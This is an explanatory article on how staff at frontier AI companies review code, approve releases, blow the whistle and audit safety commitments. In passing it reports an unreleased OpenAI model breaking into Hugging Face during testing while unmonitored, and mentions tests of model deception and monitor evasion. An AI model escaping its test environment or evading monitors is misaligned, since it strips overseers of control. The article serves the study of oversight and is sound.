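# Internal oversight and whistleblowing by technical staff at AI companies

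## Why might staff be able to stop a dangerous AI project?

Internal oversight at an AI company means the procedures that people inside the company use to examine, approve, delay or stop its work. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger, learned of through one's work, to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. Both matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies do much of their work out of public view, so people who worry about dangerous AI have put some of their hope in the engineers and researchers who build it, who might notice problems early and could refuse to take part.

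### How a company builds and releases a model

A frontier model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. These numbers are set through training rather than written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, divides the work into six stages. Developers and data workers first collect and clean the training data, which can take a lot of labour. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips then run for weeks or months while the model learns patterns from that data. In post-training, developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones, alternating between adjusting and testing until they are satisfied with the results. This stage also takes a lot of labour, though machine-generated data has begun to reduce the amount. Engineers next join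 the model to other software, such as a chat interface and filters that block harmful requests. The last two stages are deployment, then monitoring and updates.

Some of the tests during development are for dangerous abilities, such as whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Most leading developers have a safety framework, which is a published set of rules on which dangers the company tests for and which safeguards it must have before continuing development.

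AI companies often use a model for their own work, which is called internal deployment, before outsiders know it exists. These models write research code, generate training data, run evaluations and maintain the company's core systems (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). A flaw or hidden instruction in one of them could pass into its successors, and there is little outside oversight of internal deployment.

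Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the skilled human work in AI development broadly into engineering (writing code, setting up computing infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next). AI has taken over a large part of both. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's own model, Claude, was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. It also finds that people still set the general direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Senior staff, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, make most of those decisions.

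### What insiders know, and what they do

An insider is anyone whose work gives them access to a developer's non-public systems or decisions, including employees, contractors, board members and visiting evaluators. There are two reasons to think insiders could stop a dangerous project, and an invented case shows how each works.

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires staff to test, before any release, whether the new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. An engineer preparing the release looks for the result and finds that her colleagues tested an earlier version but not the one customers will get, because management had moved the launch up by two weeks.

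An outsider would have had great trouble finding this. The company's public report on the model would mention the test, and customers would see a product that works. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, observes that most information about developers' practices comes from the developers' own deliberate disclosures. Employees who speak up can reveal what a company has not chosen to disclose. Their expertise matters as well as their access. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) points out that understanding an AI system's risks often takes deep familiarity with that system. The engineer may know that the later version had extra training in biology, which makes the old result nearly useless, while an inspector with the same file could easily miss that.

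Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, gives a current example of the gap between what staff and outsiders know. The Axios report draws on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and said that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. Because the sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, only people at the two companies can judge whether the sources are right.

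The other reason is that the release still needs the engineer's labour. She can decline to finish her part until someone runs the test. Her manager may then try to persuade her to continue, or give the job to a colleague, who will probably ask why. If the test takes two days, running it may be the easiest option.

Engineers' leverage depends on how hard they are to replace. At the start of 2025, a venture capitalist argued in Brookings' *Researchers United?* that losing staff could be fatal to an AI lab, and repeated one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The essay is about as hopeful as any in the literature, but it concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release and that others will replace those who resign.

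Staff probably have less leverage now than they once did. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, its contract to supply AI to the Pentagon, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs and cost-cutting have reduced employees' influence across the technology sector. The journalist Garrison Lovely expects that influence to fall further, arguing in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that researchers are making themselves replaceable, since a company whose AI can do AI research will be able to buy chips instead of employing staff. The forum post *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that a threat to leave works only if leaving creates a problem that the lab cannot solve another way. An engineer who refuses to do a task has almost no leverage if an AI agent can finish it the same day.

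An employee who knows that a test is missing can tell someone, even if the company no longer needs her labour. Staff should therefore keep the influence that comes from their knowledge for longer than the influence that comes from their labour. But their knowledge is shrinking too, and they can't raise the alarm about work that none of them has looked at. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50.

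### Three different dangers

The skipped test is a case of negligence under commercial pressure. The people in the story want to launch on time, and none of them wants anyone to make a virus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of development can push companies to put speed before risk management. Mills quotes no executive who says this, but she reports that employees fear their leaders will choose profit over safety. The companies dispute this. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. Insiders are in a fairly strong position to stop negligence, because the company's own rules support them and its leaders may well welcome the warning. Accidents in which a model acts against its developer's wishes mostly count as negligence too,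 at least where better testing or more patience would have prevented them.

Staff and management normally both want to prevent misuse by outsiders, such as a customer who uses the model to plan an attack or a foreign intelligence service that copies the weights and runs the model without safeguards. Staff contribute mostly by doing ordinary work well. They build filters, watch for suspicious use, secure the servers, and object when someone proposes to weaken any of these protections.

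Misuse by the company's own leaders is the hardest danger for staff to deal with. Charnock and colleagues repeat a worry from earlier work that people inside a lab could misuse its most capable internal systems, or concentrate power in their own hands, with nobody outside watching. A chief executive who wanted to do this could do it through internal deployment, without releasing anything. An employee who followed the usual advice to take concerns up the chain of command would then alert the wrongdoer.

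Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass harm or seize power unlawfully, whether by outsiders or by the people who control the system. Statutes set their own thresholds for "catastrophic risk". Negligence falls outside this definition, but it can enable misuse, as it would if the untested model turned out to be good at virology. The distinction matters because the same safeguard can work much better against one danger than another. For example, a rule that the chief executive must approve every release may help against a careless product team, but it does nothing to stop a malicious chief executive.

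### What an insider can do

The engineer has seven courses open to her, listed here roughly from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Course | What it can achieve | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Clears up a misunderstanding, or gets a forgotten test done the same day | Very little, though a false answer may settle the matter too soon |
| Object | Puts the concern on record, so that nobody can later plead ignorance | Some goodwill; the decision stays where it was |
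| Refuse | Withholds labour and forces a delay, or at least a conversation | Perhaps the job, and any say in how a replacement does the work |
| Escalate | Reaches someone who can overrule the manager, such as a safety officer or the board | The manager's trust, and surprise if senior people are themselves the problem |
| Report to an authority | Brings in someone whom the company does not employ and who may be able to compel answers | Control over what happens next, and often a future at the company |
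| Go public | Reaches legislators, customers and staff elsewhere when private routes have failed | Legal protection in many cases, and secrecy that may have had a good purpose |
| Resign | Withdraws labour for good and lends weight to a warning | Access, income, and the chance to object next time |

These options are ordered by severity, which has little to do with how well each one works. Staff also don't have to try them in order. For example, an engineer who suspects the chief executive of plotting something would be foolish to raise it with the chief executive first.

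There is a good case for reporting ordinary negligence inside the company first. Wilson and colleagues, who sort disclosures by whether they go to the employer, the government or the public, argue that internal reporting makes early correction more likely because the company can fix the problem without the financial and reputational damage of exposure. They add that staff need another place to report if the company does nothing. Whether an authority can then help depends on the law. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues warned that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy, which is roughly what happens in the invented case, might not break any law. California and New York have since legally required some developers to have safety frameworks, so the engineer in that case is probably in a better position now.

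Staff use their labour most directly when they refuse work. American aviation workers may refuse work that they reasonably believe would violate safety regulations, as Wilson and colleagues describe. Google DeepMind staff in Britain, who voted to unionise in May 2026, want a broader individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, even when no regulation would be broken. Lovely recounts that they are also considering "research strikes", in which staff would avoid work likely to improve Google's main AI products but keep making minor updates so that nobody notices. This could hurt the company somewhat. But management has no reason to change course over a slowdown it doesn't notice, so research strikes seem a poor way to make it run a missing test.

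In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named the two basic responses to a failing organisation "exit", which means leaving, and "voice", which means trying to change things by complaint or proposal. Voice conveys the reasons for discontent, whereas exit alone shows only that something is wrong. The first to leave are often the people best able to explain the problem.

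Every option above resignation in the table is a form of voice, although refusal also involves a little exit. Exit and voice can support each other. A manager listens more carefully to an engineer who could quickly get another job, and resigning with a public explanation is both exit and voice. They can also work against each other. If the engineer quits quietly, the release goes ahead and one fewer person at the company knows about the test.

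### What has to go right

Staff can stop a dangerous project only if someone notices the danger, someone speaks up, and someone with power acts. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all three happen is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the check would fail about two times in three even though each step is fairly reliable.

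A large staff makes it more likely that someone will notice a danger and report it. If ten people have seen the same problem and each independently has a one in five chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. In practice their decisions are not independent, because colleagues watch each other for cues, may all fear the same retaliation, and may have signed the same confidentiality agreements, a central complaint of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter from current and former AI company employees. If each of the ten is waiting for another to act, the chance of a report could be closer to one in five. Compartmentalisation, or dividing a project so that each person sees only part of it, also reduces the number who notice a problem.

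Having more staff helps much less with the last condition, because hiring more engineers doesn't add leaders with the power to act. This hardly matters in the invented case, where a decent manager who hears about the missing test can order it that afternoon. But it matters a great deal when the leaders themselves intend the harm, because someone else must then have the power to stop them. That might be a board, a regulator or a court. It might also be the staff, if enough of them stop work together and the project cannot continue without them.

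## How do staff review code, models and releases, and who can refuse approval?

At most software companies, an engineer can hold up a colleague's change to the code by declining to approve it. For decisions about whole models, staff test the model and write up the risks, and then a chief executive or a few senior people decide what to do. A veto is the power to stop a step by refusing approval, not just to advise against it. Technical staff at frontier developers have many small vetoes over code and access, but almost none over training, internal deployment or release.

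### The routine checks

AI companies use code for nearly everything, including preparing training data, blocking harmful requests and running tests. An engineer who wants to change the code edits a separate copy, and automated tests run on it. A colleague then reads the changed lines, asks questions, and either approves the change or sends it back. The software that stores the shared code blocks the change until it has that approval.

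Code review catches honest mistakes, such as an edit that switches off a filter. It also forces anyone who wants to insert something harmful to get it past a second reader. But it finds fewer faults than people expect. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found that teams at Microsoft reviewed code mainly to find defects, but got much of the benefit from sharing knowledge and suggesting other solutions. Reviewers also mostly judge whether the code does what its author intends, not whether it should be done at all, so code that gives a few executives private use of an unrestricted model could pass review if it is well written. As AI writes more of the code, people read a smaller share of it.

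Companies ask for a second person's approval for the most sensitive actions even when no code changes, such as when someone needs access to a model's weights. In October 2024, Anthropic described planned controls under which nobody would have standing access to the weights. An employee who needed them would give a reason, get another employee's approval, and receive temporary access with only the permissions needed. By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting two-party controls on its models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, lists approval by several people among its protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption and detailed logging.

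Two-person approval works well against a lone thief, a stolen password or a rash decision, but it does little against two people who agree with each other, and it may not do much when the person asking is the approver's boss. Companies don't always plan for determined insiders either. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard at the time had to withstand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety framework, gives the reason in its list of past changes, which is that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the level of risk.

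Logs record who did what and when. They don't directly prevent anything, but they deter people who expect someone to look, and they give investigators evidence afterwards. To prepare for AI that can automate research, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including worrying behaviour by human insiders. Logging and monitoring only help if they are switched on. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to computing costs. Because of that cost, companies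 will be tempted to monitor only the models they expect to be dangerous, and they will sometimes be wrong about which ones are.

Capability tests are supposed to improve those guesses. OpenAI's main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), distinguishes automated tests, which staff run on every model it covers, from slower "deep dives" such as laboratory studies and probing by human experts. Staff test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later get it to do more.

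These tests are best at catching negligence, because they can show a team that its model is more dangerous than anyone assumed. They miss abilities that the testers don't know how to draw out. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it judged the risk minimal. Tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and found that most got close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

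Safeguard testers assume that the model could do harm and check whether the protections around it hold. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the protections before a real attacker does. OpenAI suggests measuring how much effort a successful attack takes and how quickly the company repairs a newly discovered weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of resistance to manipulation by users, of deception in coding work and of attempts to evade monitors, as well as evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research. Red-teaming is probably the best routine check against misuse by customers, but it is much weaker against insiders, who may have tools with fewer restrictions than the public product.

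The last check is a written risk assessment that brings together the results of the earlier checks. OpenAI produces a Capabilities Report, which gives the test results, and a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each to a protection, and estimates the remaining risk. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must also explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Writing the assessment exposes gaps that no single test would show. In the invented case of the missing virus test, a careful reader might notice that the results came from an earlier version. But the report can contain only what its writers know and are willing to include, and the people who decide on the launch may already have picked a date.

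### Who makes the final decision

OpenAI has the most explicit approval chain. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets up a Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, which reads the reports and recommends whether to deploy a model, test it further or add protections. The chief executive or a delegate then decides what to do, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

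Under the framework, the group only advises. Leaders can decide without it, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a launch by failing to reach a view. Leaders also appoint its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The group does decide some preliminary questions itself, such as whether a doubtful case falls under the framework and whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. These decisions matter because crossing a threshold triggers requirements that the company has promised to meet.

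Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since, most recently in July. Under the current version, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about training and deployment. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company, elect some of its directors and will eventually elect a majority.

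There is one exception. If a major part of Anthropic's case for a risky step is that competitors' models already pose much of the same risk, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Almost any company could use that argument to excuse almost anything, so a stronger check seems sensible here.

The policy does not cover disagreements between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions about training and deployment, so the natural reading is that either of them can block a decision. That would give the officer a veto, and no other employee below the chief executive has anything like one in OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework.

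Google DeepMind is vaguer about who decides. Under the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, staff write a safety case when a model reaches a critical level of some dangerous capability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. An "appropriate corporate governance body" must find it adequate before the model's general release. The previous version, from February 2025, gave examples of such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council, but did not name a person who makes the final decision.

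| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Staff, with outside testers for some models | In-house experts, usually with outside feedback | Staff, with outside testers for some models |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | The experts who draft the Risk Report; other staff comment | The staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person the chief executive chooses | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
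| Who can override | The board | The board and the trust must approve when the case leans on competitors' risks; otherwise they learn of the decision afterwards | No one named |

Stelling and colleagues found similar vagueness in most of the twelve frameworks, where it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median company scored 0% for having an executive dedicated to risk, while Anthropic scored 75%. The study covers written commitments, so it is better evidence of what staff can cite than of how well any company's process works. It also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

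OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in who can change the rules. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and leaders then decide, as they do on releases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the trust. On paper, then, executives can change the rules more easily at OpenAI.

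OpenAI's framework has two danger levels for models. "High" requires protections before release, and "Critical" requires them during development as well. If a model reaches Critical before the company has worked out what protections would be adequate, OpenAI must halt development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its model Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest training run on hold. She also reports that it began rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and, in the company's view, no longer fitted its systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given to any model. The system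 card is dated 3 September.

The episode is fairly good evidence that a test result can slow a company down when its leaders take it seriously. It also shows how much depends on the leaders, because OpenAI's leaders had the final say on whether the new protections were good enough while they were rewriting the document that required those protections.

The law gives some of these promises more force. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that California's SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate framework for legal compliance. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary, while OpenAI's legal framework refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on deployment. It is therefore unclear whether California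 could fine either company just for skipping a step in the approval chain. Whether an engineer can cite a rule as legally binding may depend on which document it is in.

### What must happen before internal deployment

OpenAI and Anthropic require less before they use a model themselves than before they sell it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers internal systems if they are significant agents (models that can carry out tasks on their own) and are substantially more capable than earlier ones. A model rated High for hacking ability needs protections against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, a model needs protections during development, whatever the company plans to do with it.

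The company's legal framework allows continued development and internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable, and requires staff to record why they think it is and what might change their minds. The framework covers internal models only in some cases. In those cases it addresses the risk that a model evades human oversight, but not the risk that a model follows a malicious executive's instructions.

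OpenAI has tightened its practice since the Hugging Face break-in. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. It is still writing the framework for this and regards full safety cases as a distant goal. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out protections in three stages: sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against large-scale misuse after release. Outsiders can see less of the middle stage. The Astra system card runs to more than seventy pages, and its section on internal deployment takes up less than one.

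Anthropic relies more on explaining its decisions after making them. Under its policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, but the policy sets out no separate procedure that every internal model must go through before use. If the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, though the model may already be writing code for its successor during that time. The next Risk Report must then examine whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable. At a minimum, these reports cover any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy.

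In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for accelerating AI research. As written, this is the most direct of the three requirements, because the review comes before deployment. Kodama and Chen describe a California requirement that large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This does not give the office any power of approval.

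Anthropic comes closest to addressing misuse by a company's own leaders. In its policy, it recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. It suggests restricting and monitoring everyone, including the chief executive. But these recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

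### One model from training to release

Suppose the engineer who found the missing virus test had worked on the same model from the start, at an imaginary company with rules much like the published ones.

Early in training, a colleague proposes to reduce logging to save computing power. The engineer is the required reviewer for that part of the code, and she refuses to approve the change. Her refusal blocks it unless her manager appoints another reviewer, which would take a deliberate decision and leave a record. A few weeks later, a researcher asks for access to the weights and gives a vague reason. She is the second approver, and she refuses again. This blocks access until the researcher gives a better reason or another authorised person agrees.

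Halfway through, tests suggest that the model is much better at biology than anyone forecast, and she thinks the run should stop. From here on she can only advise. At a company organised like OpenAI, she could show the result to the safety group. If the group found that the model had crossed a threshold, the framework would require certain protections. But she can't declare the threshold crossed herself or stop the run while others decide.

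Next, management wants to give the model to the company's own researchers. Her position is weakest at this stage because there may be no public launch date, no outside tester and no report for her to comment on, and colleagues who want to use the model will probably find her objection annoying. If she thinks the model's monitoring is inadequate, she can tell whoever approves internal use, but she may not be able to find out who that is.

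Suppose a staff member discovers at release that colleagues tested the wrong version of a model. Anthropic sends written criticism from staff to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer along with the Risk Report, and afterwards to the board and the trust. Her criticism would only be advisory, but her manager could not easily suppress it. She would first need to see the evidence. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised the complete report to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received the complete report. At OpenAI, she could report a possible breach of the company's framework and ask for a summary of the test results and of the safety group's recommendation. How OpenAI then handles her report depends on its internal reporting channels.

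She can't veto the training run or the release, but her objection to the release is stronger. It rests on a fact that anyone can check, and the company has publicly promised to run the test. An executive who overrules her has to break a stated rule, and possibly a legal duty. Her objection to the training run was a judgement about risk, so an executive could reasonably disagree with it.

### The GPT-4 test in India

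A review process can also fail because people launch without asking for approval. The best-known case dates from 2022, before any of the current frameworks existed. It involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that looked fairly strong on paper and was supposed to review new models for serious risks before their release.

Kevin Roose's June 2024 *New York Times* article, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, reported an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo said Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it learned of the tests.

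Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The company later acknowledged that small trials had included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the trials beforehand. It said the board approved the work later. OpenAI responded to the wider criticism in Roose's article by defending its safety record and its scientific approach to risk.

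In her 2025 book *The Optimist*, the journalist Keach Hagey described how OpenAI's directors found out about the breach. After a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it, an employee with no formal power stopped one of them in a hallway and asked whether the board knew. There is no public evidence that the Indian trial caused serious harm, and the model was far weaker than today's. The case is still useful because it shows how the board's power to withhold approval had no effect. Nobody brought the decision to the board, and the directors had to learn of it informally from staff.

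### Should staff have a veto?

The usual argument for limiting staff to advice is that a veto could delay urgent fixes. When attackers are exploiting a weakness, a company may need to change a model's protections within hours, and waiting for a reviewer who is asleep or undecided could do real damage. OpenAI's ban on filibusters addresses this risk, but it also applies to launches that could easily wait two weeks. The framework also has a fast track for urgent risks, so the company could have kept a veto for ordinary launches and made an exception for emergencies.

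Accountability is a better argument for letting the chief executive decide, because everyone then knows whom to blame. If several people hold vetoes, each can assume that another will catch the problem, and executives can blame the reviewer who signed off. A reviewer may also object too often, since she will be blamed for a disaster she approved but few people will thank her for letting a good product through on time. Executives, however, have incentives to object too rarely, as the missing virus test illustrates.

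The people who ran the tests know the most about the model, while executives know more about the law, the company's finances and what competitors are about to release. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others press on, the least careful ones will set the pace. A biologist reviewing one model is poorly placed to assess that claim. That doesn't mean executives should assess it alone, because they have an obvious interest in believing it.

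How much a veto adds depends mostly on how well leaders respond to a reviewer's advice. Suppose a company plans 100 releases, two of them dangerous, and a reviewer objects to 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. On average, she objects to 1.6 dangerous releases and 9.8 safe ones. With a veto, she stops every release she objects to.

Now suppose she can only advise, but the chief executive looks into each objection and upholds 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the mistaken ones. The company stops 1.44 dangerous releases and delays 2.94 safe ones. With a veto, she would stop only 0.16 more dangerous releases and delay 6.86 more safe ones, or about 43 for each extra dangerous release stopped. If the chief executive is in a hurry and upholds just 20% of objections, right or wrong, the company stops only 0.32 dangerous releases. A veto would then stop 1.28 more, with about six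 more safe releases delayed for each.

Six short delays are worth accepting if they prevent a catastrophe, and even 43 might be. This supports giving reviewers a veto for the gravest risks, unless they raise far more false alarms than this one. The case for a veto is strongest where leaders tend to ignore reviewers, but those leaders are also the least likely to grant one or to appoint an independent-minded person to hold it. A veto for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would be less effective than it sounds while the chief executive can replace the group's members every year.

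European rules try to protect the advice instead. Kodama and Chen report that developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must let staff openly challenge decisions about risk, and must keep risk managers independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. This should help with negligence, where leaders may not have heard about a risk, but it offers little protection against a leader who knows about the risk and doesn't care.

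The most promising arrangement is probably to give a designated engineer a veto on specific factual grounds and an advisory role on everything else. She could refuse to certify a release if the required tests had not run on that version, the promised protections were not switched on, or the written assessment did not exist. Because these facts can be checked, she would have few chances to block a launch out of excessive caution, and executives would lose little by accepting her refusal. They would still decide whether to take a known risk, and would be accountable for that decision. It is much harder to settle whether one objector should be able to stop a project because of such a risk.

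Even a narrow veto needs something to enforce it. A code reviewer's refusal is binding because the software does not accept a change without an approval. The joint safety board had no such mechanism in 2022, so Microsoft could run its trial in India without asking the board. For a release veto to work the same way, the system that gives users, including the company's own staff, access to a model should block that access until the required people have approved it.

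## Who checks that a company follows its own safety rules?

Software can block a release that lacks the required approvals, but most safety rules need a person to check them, for example to judge whether the virus test was any good or whether the risk assessment left out an awkward result. At an AI company, the people best placed to do this usually work for the executives who want to launch the model.

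The board of directors sits above those executives. It is legally responsible for overseeing risk and can replace the chief executive, which makes it the most powerful check inside the company, but it is badly informed. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that outside directors work part-time and rely on executives for information, and that executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the board (the principal) depends on executives (its agents) who know more about the risks than it does.

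In the invented case of the missing virus test, the chief executive might tell the board that the biology tests are complete. That would be true of the earlier version of the model, and a director who didn't know about the later version would have no reason to ask about it. OpenAI's board has had similar trouble. Its directors learned about the GPT-4 trial in India from an employee in a hallway, and those who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them.

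### The three lines model

Many large companies, especially in finance, organise their checks using the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. Each "line" is a group of people with a different job.

The teams that make the product are the first line, and they are responsible for its risks. At an AI company, they include the engineers who train a model and prepare it for release. They would run the virus test and strengthen the model's safeguards if the result was bad.

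The second line helps those teams and challenges them. A safety team might decide which tests a new model needs and tell the engineers that five sample questions about viruses are too few. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does roughly this job.

Internal auditors are the third line. They don't build models or choose the tests, so they aren't checking their own work. An auditor might pick a model that the company released in March, get the records of its virus test, and compare the version that colleagues tested with the version that customers received. She would report her findings to the board, usually through its audit committee. The board would then hear from the chief risk officer about how large the risks are, and from the head of internal audit about how far it can trust the chief risk officer's account.

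Auditors don't have to examine everything to find violations. Suppose a developer deployed 20 model versions last year and skipped a required test on four of them. There are 4,845 ways to choose four versions out of 20, and 1,820 of them include none of the four with skipped tests. An auditor who checks four versions at random therefore has a 1 − 1,820/4,845, or about 62%, chance of finding at least one skipped test. If management chooses the four versions, that chance could be zero, because management could choose only versions that were tested.

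### The case for internal auditors

Schuett argues that auditors would find safety practices that don't work. Developers do much of their own testing, and people who want to launch a model may play down a worrying result without realising it. Promises to pause can make this worse, because a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to judge the safeguards adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff discuss test results, interview people and read documents to see whether staff are following the safety framework or only completing the formalities. They would report to the board whatever they found.

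Schuett also suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but her research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. An auditor doesn't answer to the research lead or his superiors in management. The auditor could take the matter to the board and advise the engineer on how to protect herself. Because the auditor works for the company, the engineer could also share secret or dangerous material without sending it outside the company.

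Schuett concedes that this is not a typical job for internal auditors. It could also be awkward, because an auditor has to be fair to the research lead as well and can't act as the engineer's advocate. But the engineer would at least reach someone whose job is to tell the board about problems.

Schuett also concedes that auditors annoy people and slow things down, and that a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months. He replies that delay can be in a company's own interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Google's parent, Alphabet, lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example shows that a rushed launch can be expensive, but not that an auditor would have caught the mistakes. He also acknowledges that auditors need to be good at the work, that few people know both auditing and AI, and that nobody had developed a method for auditing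 frontier AI when he wrote.

His most serious concession is that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. Internal audit should work well against negligence, where the board wants to know about the problem, but much less well against a chief executive who has filled the board with allies, since the auditor's report would go to those allies. Studies in other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies are probably more likely to have good auditors to begin with.

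### What the companies have set up

None of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function when Schuett made his argument. When Stelling and colleagues later scored the written commitments in twelve companies' safety frameworks, seven got 0% for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest with 50%, while Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 got 25% each. None of the twelve companies had set up a central team to coordinate all of its work on AI risk.

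Developers have done more about the second line, but they tend not to separate it clearly from the first. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. The officer now shares release decisions with the chief executive, and so can't also check them independently. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, but both bodies still need someone to tell them what to ask about.

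The newest commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they agreed to four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards. This is close to the three lines model with outside auditors added.

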